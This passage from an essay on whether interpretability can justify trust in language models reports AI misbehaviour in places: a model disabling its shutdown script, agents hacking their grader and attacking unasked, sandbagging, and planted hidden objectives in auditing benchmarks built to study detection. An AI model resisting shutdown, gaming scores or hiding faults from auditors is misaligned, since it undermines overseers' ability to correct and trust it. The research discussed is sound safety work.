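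Researchers are a long way from this kind of understanding. Gao describes one demanding test of whether they understand a model's features. They write an explanation of when each feature is active, such as "when the text mentions a blood thinner", and predict its activations from the explanation alone. They then replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanations are complete, the model should work as well as before. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones.

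Interpretability research has made some progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easier to read, whereas the earlier researchers studied an ordinary one. Gao's next target is a readable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

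One commenter noticed that Gao had argued mainly for better debugging, and asked what "ambitious" understanding would add. The commenter argued that to answer a question about a model with certainty, a person would have to know that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and that no human can keep that much detail in mind. A less certain answer might still be useful, but the commenter saw little reason to call a project that seeks such answers ambitious.

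Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of a model's data even if no good explanation covered all of it. Local explanations could still be enough for the hospital, which needs to trust the model only for adult inpatients with typed notes. But it would need a reliable way to tell when a record fell outside the region the engineers had explained.

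### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers will ever find the explanations Gao wants. They regard language models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak connections between their parts. Meteorologists forecast rain without following every molecule. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

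They also warn that a summary of a model leaves out edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The engineers might correctly report that the hospital's model copies medicines from the current prescription list. This is a good summary of its behaviour, but it omits what the model does when a patient has two lists that disagree.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that more than a decade of research has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. One of their examples is saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drive a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when layers of the model were set to random values, so they could not have shown what the model had learned. In another example, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. Those parts performed worse when the team slightly changed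 the task's format, so the explanation was incomplete.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's judgment of what interpretability research has produced now looks too harsh. OpenAI's researchers relied on a sparse autoencoder, one of the methods the pair list as disappointments, when they repaired misaligned models. The argument about length is better, but it applies to a complete explanation, which a doctor does not need. She might only want to know whether the model treats coded records differently from named ones, and the answer could fit in a paragraph even if an explanation of the rest of the model could not.

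Potts rejects the wider claim that models are too complex to understand. He points out that people designed these networks and can run them repeatedly under identical conditions, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He is right that such experiments are easier, but clinical trials are still necessary despite biologists' success, so the comparison is a better argument for studying models than for trusting them without tests.

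Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a way of looking inside models called representation engineering, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity spread across many neurons without tracing each step of the computation. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of its rivals. Someone could agree with everything he and Hiscott write about mechanisms and still think that trust requires this coarser kind of internal evidence.

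### Nanda's charge of a double standard

Nanda no longer thinks that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in tests, but he thinks that people who reject behavioural tests for this reason are applying a double standard, because they demand near-certainty from tests and overlook equally serious problems with interpretability. Interpretability's best tools have built-in errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception cannot easily show that they didn't miss it. He also asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule deception out.

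Nanda expects neither approach to make a superintelligent system safe with high reliability, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is more hopeful about the powerful but less extreme systems that will come first, where he thinks several imperfect safeguards could do a lot of good.

He later added a correction because Amodei's essay had not quite claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path. Amodei may have moved closer to that claim since. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports a January 2026 interview with him in *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026). According to its summary, testing a model only through conversation is extremely dangerous, and mechanistic interpretability is the only reliable path to safe AI. The wording is the site's, so Amodei may have put it more cautiously.

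Nanda's question about percentages is harder to answer than it looks. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier debate between Nanda and sceptics of the field, the participants discussed a way to score an explanation. Researchers replace the model, or part of it, with what the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text:

share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − Lₘ)

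Here Lₘ is the model's prediction error, Lₑ is the error after the replacement, and L₀ is the error of a crude predictor, such as one that uses only word frequencies. An explanation scores 100% if the replacement does as well as the model, and 0% if it does no better than the crude predictor.

High scores are misleading because even a weak language model is far better than the crude predictor. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring under 98% would predict text no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could cover grammar and common facts but leave out whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous. Another participant replied that the differences that matter for safety are probably in a few crucial places, so a general score may not be the right measure.

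The best result they discussed explained 77% of what a single attention head did in GPT-2 Small, a very early model, or 30–40% under a more specific explanation. If the part of the hospital's model that recognises tests is small, the engineers could explain far more than this and still miss it.

To get around the problem, a reader of Nanda's post proposed that if researchers ever understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Someone warned in reply that current methods could carry hidden information into the "understood" part, for example in the exact strength of each feature.

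### Why the errors need to be independent

Nanda wants internal evidence because it may catch some of the problems that behavioural tests miss. It can do this even if it is less accurate than the tests, provided that it tends to go wrong on different models. If a test and an inspection each look for a faulty model, the chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(test misses) × P(inspection misses, given that the test missed).

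Suppose the hospital's first test misses 10 of every 100 faulty models. The hospital can run only one more check, and the invented figures below compare three possibilities.

| Second check | Faulty models it misses on its own, out of 100 | How many of the first test's 10 misses it also misses | Faulty models that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another behavioural test | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Internal inspection with some of the same blind spots | 30 | 6 | 6 |
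| Internal inspection with independent errors | 30 | 3 | 3 |

On its own, the second behavioural test misses problems one-third as often as either inspection, but it adds the least because a model that recognises one set of test records will probably recognise another. Internal evidence is most valuable when a model can recognise tests, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

Adding a second check also makes the hospital reject more sound models. If each check independently rejects 5 out of 100 sound models, using both will reject nearly 10 out of 100.

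Nanda does not estimate how independent the errors are, and there are reasons to expect some overlap. Engineers who inspect the model while it summarises the pharmacists' test records will learn little about how it handles scanned letters if the records include none. If they trained a deception probe on obvious lies, it could miss the same subtle lies that a human reader misses. The best way to measure the overlap would be to plant faults in many models, apply both checks to each, and count how often they miss the same faults.

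### The move to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has reorganised its work along these lines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks compute. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI and finds a "proxy task", a related test it can run on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and develops new ones only when those fail.

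The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For the first half of 2024, the researchers judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how the improvement was useful. The researchers learned more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

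Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

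In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called it a "narrow" ambition to reverse engineer a model completely to be sure that it contains no deception. He is more interested in cases where a model has already done something alarming, such as adding a security hole to important monitoring code, and researchers have to establish whether it was malicious or merely confused. This is a debugging problem because it begins with a known event. He also said that interpretability is "not a silver bullet".

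Some researchers object to the new approach, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and could never have passed a test of usefulness in advance. Their example is Newton, who could not have predicted what mechanics would be good for. The team accepts that curiosity can be very effective, but wants researchers to stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and check their findings on a real task. Gao objects that methods nobody understands may fail without warning, and that many pragmatic methods are certain to fail eventually.

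Gao's objection is more serious for trust than for debugging. An engineer can check whether a fault is gone even if she doesn't understand the method she used to fix it. A doctor who relies on the same method for next year's model needs some reason to think it will still work, and success on this year's proxy task is only indirect evidence. The team acknowledges this danger with the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get an excellent score and still miss every strategic lie.

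### Anthropic's change of direction and Potts's bet

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on understanding models' mechanisms fully, but over the past year has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for problems that a model does not put into words. Finding root causes is debugging, while monitoring has more to do with trust, because people have better grounds for letting a model work alone if they can catch its failures as they happen.

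Amodei has also changed his mind, but about how fast AI should advance. In 2025 he compared AI to a bus that people could steer but not stop, and called for interpretability to catch up. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "We need to slow down." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes Amodei's essay from the same month as "a real reversal". Amodei gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of agents had attacked targets without being asked to. Those agents also tried to hack the grader scoring them, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's scores alone. Amodei evidently still thinks people need to understand these models, and doubts they will do so in time at the current pace.

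Ball also quotes Amodei on Anthropic's model reports, which run to hundreds of pages. Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A hospital that bases its trust on such a report is therefore relying on Anthropic's choices about what to disclose as well as on its science.

Potts asks what he would do if his livelihood and reputation depended on judging the risk of a particular model in a particular use. He would pay for a "massive amount" of adversarial testing, with large and varied teams of people and AI systems trying to expose the model's weaknesses. For now, he would base his main risk assessments on their findings. He would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term. At first, analysing activations would support the testing. Later, it would help him find other strategies when the tests began to fail, as he thinks they inevitably will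 once the stakes are higher and the conditions more adversarial.

This is persuasive partly because Potts is an interpretability researcher and might have been expected to favour his own field. At the hospital, his testers would try to provoke faults with scanned letters, contradictory medicine lists and patients who had stopped taking warfarin years ago. They would probably find more faults than by checking another 3,000 ordinary records. In August 2025, he treated the failure of such tests as a future problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that frontier model developers may need the second half of his plan sooner than he expected.

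## How much a clean inspection should raise trust

Suppose the hospital follows Potts's plan. After the testers have finished, a team of engineers spends a month looking inside the model for anything that would make it list a medicine the patient does not take, and finds nothing. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability promises "greater assurances for AI systems", and a clean report is the most obvious form of such assurance. The doctor now has a clean report and wants to know how much more she should trust the summaries.

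Ruling out faults usually requires examining more of a model than finding one does. The engineers could repair the warfarin error without examining the rest of the model. But inspectors who report that a model is clean are claiming that faults of a certain kind are absent, or at least rare, and finding none in the parts they examined is very little evidence about the rest.

### Bayes' rule and the value of a clean report

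Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has a fault after a clean report:

P(fault | clean) = P(clean | fault) × P(fault) / P(clean)

P(fault) is the chance of a fault before the inspection. P(clean | fault) is how often the inspectors miss a fault when there is one, and P(clean) is how often they give a clean report across all models, faulty or sound.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital's model has a hidden fault of the relevant kind. The inspection catches 60% of such faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have the fault, and the inspection catches 60 of them and misses 40. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes the other 855. Of the 105 flagged models, 60 have the fault, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 57%. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 have the fault, so a clean report lowers the chance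 only to about 4.5%.

If the inspection catches only 20% of faults, 80 faulty models pass, and a clean report leaves the chance of a fault at about 8.6%. An alarm still triples the chance, to about 31%. The inspection would therefore be useful to engineers looking for something to repair, but the doctor would learn almost nothing from a clean report. These figures illustrate Shen's concession that interpretability is better at showing people that they should not trust a model.

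A clean report is really reassuring only if the inspection is very good. With the same starting chance of a fault and the same false alarm rate, inspectors would need to catch about 91% of faults to bring the remaining chance down to 1%, and about 99% to bring it down to 0.1%. A clean report is also less reassuring if the inspectors flag too many sound models. If they caught 60% of faults but flagged half of all sound models, a clean report would leave the chance of a fault at about 8%.

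The starting estimate also matters. A hospital that initially put the chance of a fault at 1% would lower that to about 0.4% after the better inspection, but most of its confidence would come from whatever led it to the 1% estimate. The inspection contributes only its catch rate and false-alarm rate, so the doctor should ask how those rates were measured.

### Tests with planted faults

A laboratory can measure how often a blood test misses an infection by trying it on patients whose infections doctors have confirmed another way. Nobody has a large collection of language models with confirmed natural faults, so researchers plant faults in models and ask investigators to find them.

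The Anthropic experiment that Amodei cited was one such test, an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The planted fault was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result shows that investigators could find this particular fault, but the 75% success rate is little guide to how many other faults they would miss.

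Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method and a stronger one, which produced 56 models in total.

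The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Using chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined or changed the model's internals did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have.

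The table puts some of these rates into the earlier calculation, again assuming a 10% starting chance and 5% false alarms.

| Investigation in AuditBench | Success rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, on models trained on documents, with milder training against confession | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, on all models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Chat alone, on all models | 35.5% | 7.0% |
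| Average of all tools, on models trained on conversations, with stronger training against confession | 22.2% | 8.3% |

A clean report could therefore be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how the model acquired its fault, which the hospital would not know. The benefit of internal tools also varied with the model's training. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

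These rates are only rough estimates of a catch rate. The investigator knew that every model had something to hide, and the benchmark has no sound models from which to measure a false-alarm rate. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was also a small model even when the test came out, and a stronger one would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had useful evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that just returned the expected answers to impossible problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

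Success also varied greatly between behaviours. In one group of models, the investigator noticed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, although some other tools did better. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find another behaviour, which was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

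Catch rates also varied in the automated audit of clinical models described in *How to train your model organism* (2026). The models had planted biases about race, gender or age, and the auditor found those about race most often and those about age least often. A hospital given only an overall catch rate for "bias" could easily overestimate how much evidence a clean report gives against age bias.

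### Sound models that look suspicious

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game that included sound models, and the investigators did badly (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team trained five models. Some were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. The others were sound but had odd habits meant to mislead, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which were which, using conversations, prompts and probes for deception.

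The team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two that were sandbagging, so the only model it cleared was a sandbagging one. The probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of investigators, but the result is still a reason not to assume a false-alarm rate of 5%.

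Repair worked much better in the same game. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Developers could therefore fix sandbagging without being sure that it had been present.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

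A catch rate from planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as easy to find. There is good evidence that many planted faults are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports experiments on 33 models trained for narrow purposes. An automated investigator compared each model's activations before and after that training. It could usually identify the subject of the training, even from activations on unrelated text, and it did significantly better than investigators given only the model's outputs. The paper concludes that the traces narrow training leaves in the activations are artificially strong, and that ordinary training on varied material would leave much weaker ones. The hospital's warfarin error probably left one of these weaker traces.

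Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and Taylor and colleagues think deliberately trained faults may be harder to detect than accidental ones. Nobody trained the hospital's model to hide its mistakes about warfarin. So the catch rate for natural faults could be higher or lower than the rate for planted ones, and we can't tell which from the tests alone.

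One way forward is to test methods on natural faults that researchers have already found by other means. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that relies on how quickly a model learns. They train a copy of the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of its adjustable settings change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less training to show it openly. They score the result as

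R = (behaviour after limited training) / (behaviour after full training).

Kane and colleagues' best natural example is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with public weights. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found some that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers let 5% of the settings change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, although the researchers had chosen ones that showed their behaviour clearly.

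The hospital could try this by training copies of its model on summaries with invented medicines and checking whether they learn the mistake unusually fast. To judge what counts as fast, it would need to compare the results with similar models without the fault, or with similar behaviours the model does not have. It would also need to suspect invented medicines beforehand. If the real fault were omitted allergies, the test would come back clean. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and they have too few natural cases to estimate how often it catches faults.

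Catch rates may also fall as models improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a formula for how far an audit overstates a system's good behaviour. Let C be the amount of good behaviour, U the amount of hidden misbehaviour and p the share of the misbehaviour that the audit finds. If the audit simply adds what it finds to the known failures, then

audited score − true score = (1 − p)CU / ((C + pU)(C + U)).

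The difference is zero only if the audit finds all the misbehaviour or there is none to find. Suppose C is 90, U is 10 and the audit finds 60% of the misbehaviour. The audited score is 90/96, or about 94%, and the true score is 90%. Suppose a later model has the same C but a U of 60, and hides its misbehaviour better, so that the audit finds only 10% of it. The developer could honestly report that the audited score was still about 94%, although the true score had dropped to 60%.

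### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly, so inspectors who use one never see the part it misses. Researchers call this part dark matter.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this remainder in more than 300 autoencoders for three models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the remainder. That half seems to include features the autoencoder has not learned yet, and it shrinks as autoencoders get larger. In the middle layers, the other half stayed about the same size as autoencoders got larger, provided the number of active features was fixed. The passages that larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders did.

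The persistent half appears to contain fewer missing features, which is mildly reassuring, but the model uses it. When Engels and colleagues removed it from the activations, the model's predictions worsened roughly in proportion to the amount removed.

This limits what a clean report can mean. Suppose that 30% of the faults the hospital worries about leave no trace in the listed features. Then the inspectors cannot catch more than 70% of them, however carefully they read the list, and with the earlier assumptions a clean report leaves at least a 3.4% chance of a fault. Nobody knows the real figure. An autoencoder that reconstructs 90% of the activations could miss most of the faults, if they depend on the other 10%, or it could miss none. By contrast, the dark matter was hardly a problem when the toxic persona feature activated in OpenAI's misaligned models, because the researchers could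 test the feature they had found.

The features can also change when the meaning of the text does not. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a pathogen. In the original wording, the strongest features concerned pathogens, and an inspector reading them would have blocked the request. After a small rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture.

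Rewording a sentence can change which features are strongest in a model. Overlap can be measured by taking the 20 strongest features before and after a change, and dividing the number that appear both times by the number that appear at all. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap was 37% for GPT-2 and 78% for Google's Gemma 2 2B. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, it fell to 13% and 54%. Some of this reflects a change in the model's behavior, since GPT-2 also changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of the one-word substitutions. An inspector who checked one phrasing of a patient's record and saw nothing wrong would still have little reason to be confident about another.

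### Turning an explanation into a proof

Mathematical proof avoids the need for a known catch rate. Researchers who understand a model well enough may be able to prove something about its behaviour on inputs that nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a very small model, and it is the best counterexample to the claim that understanding a mechanism can never justify trust.

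The model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to name the largest. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer and one attention head. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

They then found that the model does this with an attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number with the most weight into the answer. If the two largest numbers are 47 and 51, for example, 51 gets about 140 times as much weight as 47. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

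In the proof, a computer program calculates a number b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any model of this design, b can never be higher than the model's true accuracy. This argument makes the method attractive because if the researchers have misunderstood the model, b will be low but still a valid guarantee. A mistake in an ordinary inspection, by contrast, can produce a clean report on a faulty model.

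The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the model and gives its exact accuracy, but it would be infeasible for a model that reads patient records. The first shortcut uses the model's structure to show that it must be right about a list of four numbers if it is right about certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Far fewer lists then need checking. Further shortcuts use more of the explanation of how the model works and check even fewer cases.

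| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduce two parts of the model to their main patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what those patterns leave out | 4 million | 0.0003% |

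The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. After that, shorter proofs generally give looser guarantees because they skip details that the explanation does not fully cover. Understanding the model better can recover some of the loss. In the third proof, two parts of the model depend on the same input number. A careless version takes the worst case for each part separately, as if that number could have two values, and guarantees only 34.9%. Handling the shared number more carefully doubles the guarantee with almost no extra work.

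The last row of the table shows the main difficulty. One pattern, the size of the number, accounts for nearly everything the attention head responds to, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks like noise. The researchers cannot explain how these small leftovers from different parts of the model combine, so the proof has to assume the most harmful combination. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 10 in either direction. Someone who knows only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 100. In the real model, the worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

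Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, researchers could understand everything important about a model and still be unable to prove much about it.

The proof guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy with certainty, but a hospital that could draw inputs at random, as it could here, would do better to test the model on 3,000 of them. That would typically show, with 95% confidence, that the accuracy is above 99.5%. The proof also covers only average accuracy, so it allows the model to fail on nearly 790,000 of the possible inputs. Someone could plant a fault that appears only for a few particular combinations of numbers, and the guarantee would hardly change. Ruling out such a fault would take a proof that covers every input, which Somani's certification stage requires.

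### From toy models to language models

The method has since helped expose explanations that only seemed complete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier research groups had published different explanations of how such networks work. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn one of these explanations into a proof, the proof could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. The explanation left much about the networks unspecified, and they had to assume the worst about all of it.

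Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' more detailed explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers found that many of these did not work the way the explanation described. An ordinary experiment might not have revealed this. The earlier group had supported its explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effects, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that explanation could not be true.

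Researchers would like to produce such proofs automatically for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this could be done in principle with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a model with a single list of features. In a test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, the method proved something useful about a single step within a layer, but its guarantee for the whole model was too weak to rule anything out.

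The reason is visible in the formula for how the error grows from one layer to the next:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 and every layer added a new error of 1, the provable limit on the error would be 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second, 7 after the third and 1,023 after the tenth, even if the true error were tiny. The story-writing model is about 2,000 times smaller than the one in AuditBench, which is no longer close to the frontier.

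Ladner and Althoff have the more modest aim of proving how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from the real activation when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They managed this for individual layers of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the provable gap by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive the substitutions. They have not yet combined the results for separate layers into a proof about the whole model. They also warn that a perfectly faithful autoencoder might have no feature for the danger an inspector is looking for.

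Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with good estimates, which would not have to assume that all errors combine in the most harmful way. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had funded their work, has now had some success with this. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for predicting a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and tracks how the activations are distributed at each layer. On networks with four hidden layers, it was sometimes over 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

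The method's advantage was greatest for rare events, where testing is weakest. The pharmacists needed 3 million clean summaries to show that errors were rarer than about one in a million, so a method that could estimate such a rate directly from the weights would be very useful to the hospital. But these networks had random weights, and training gives a language model a great deal of structure that the method does not yet handle. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the records of next winter's patients. The researchers suggest that such a description might exist for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments.

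## Whether internal signals show which outputs to believe

A proof about a whole language model may be years away, but the hospital's doctor could use tonight's summary without one if she knew which statements were most likely to be wrong. She could check those against the record and rely on the others, even if the model made too many errors for her to trust every summary unchecked. A probe might be able to mark the likely errors while the model is still writing.

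### How to train a hallucination probe

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers. To get labelled examples, they had several language models answer thousands of questions that called for specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. They counted an entity as false if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information about it.

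A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of the errors, but it also wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as errors.

The researchers recorded the model's activations close to its last layer for every token (a word or part of a word). From these, the probe calculates a score:

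p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w gives a weight to each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until tokens in false entities tend to score high and other tokens low. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The probe flags an entity if its score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more false entities but also flags more true ones.

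On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that a random false entity had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a random true one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. When the threshold was set so that 10% of true entities were wrongly flagged, the probe alone caught 65% of the false ones and the version that changed the model caught 72%. Both did about as well on medical questions from a dataset they were not trained on.

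Obeso and colleagues do not consider these token scores reliable enough for production. In one test, they made the model decline to answer a question whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. This meaningfully reduced false answers but also removed about half of the correct ones.

Another reason for the hospital to be cautious is that the probes may not catch the warfarin error. Warfarin is a real drug, and the summary is wrong only because this patient does not take it. Obeso and colleagues did not design their probes to detect false connections between real things, or statements that contradict a source document. The probes may still detect more than they were trained to, since the simple one also had an AUC of 0.86 at detecting wrong answers to maths problems.

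### What a flag is worth

Suppose the hospital trains its own probe on summaries that its pharmacists have checked, and gets much better results. Of 10,000 statements, 2% are false. The probe catches 90% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 180 of the 200 false statements and 490 of the 9,800 true ones, so about 27% of the flagged statements are false. Most flags are false alarms because true statements outnumber false ones by 49 to 1.

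The unflagged statements are more useful to the doctor. Only 20 of these 9,330 are false, an error rate of about 0.2% instead of 2%. By checking the 7% of statements that are flagged, she avoids 90% of the errors. But if errors are independent, a summary with 40 unflagged statements still has about an 8% chance of containing at least one false statement, compared with 55% for 40 statements without the probe.

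The table compares this invented probe with the better version from Obeso and colleagues, again assuming that 2% of statements are false. It also shows what would happen if the hospital's probe caught only 20% of cases of a new kind of error.

| Probe | False statements caught | True statements flagged | Total flags in 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct | Error rate without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
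| Hospital's probe | 90% | 5% | 670 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | 72% | 10% | about 1,125 | 13% | 0.6% |
| Hospital's probe on a new kind of error | 20% | 5% | 530 | 8% | 1.7% |

The probe has become almost useless on the new kind of error, but the number of flags has fallen by only about a fifth, so a busy doctor might not notice. To detect the failure, the pharmacists would have to keep checking a random sample of unflagged statements. In a sample of 1,000, they should expect about 2 errors if the probe still works and about 17 if it does not.

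### Asking the same question several times

The hospital could also look for doubtful statements without access to the model's activations. It could have the model summarise a record five times and flag any medicine that does not appear in every version. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods based on this idea. SelfCheckGPT flags sentences that the model's other answers contradict. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

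H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

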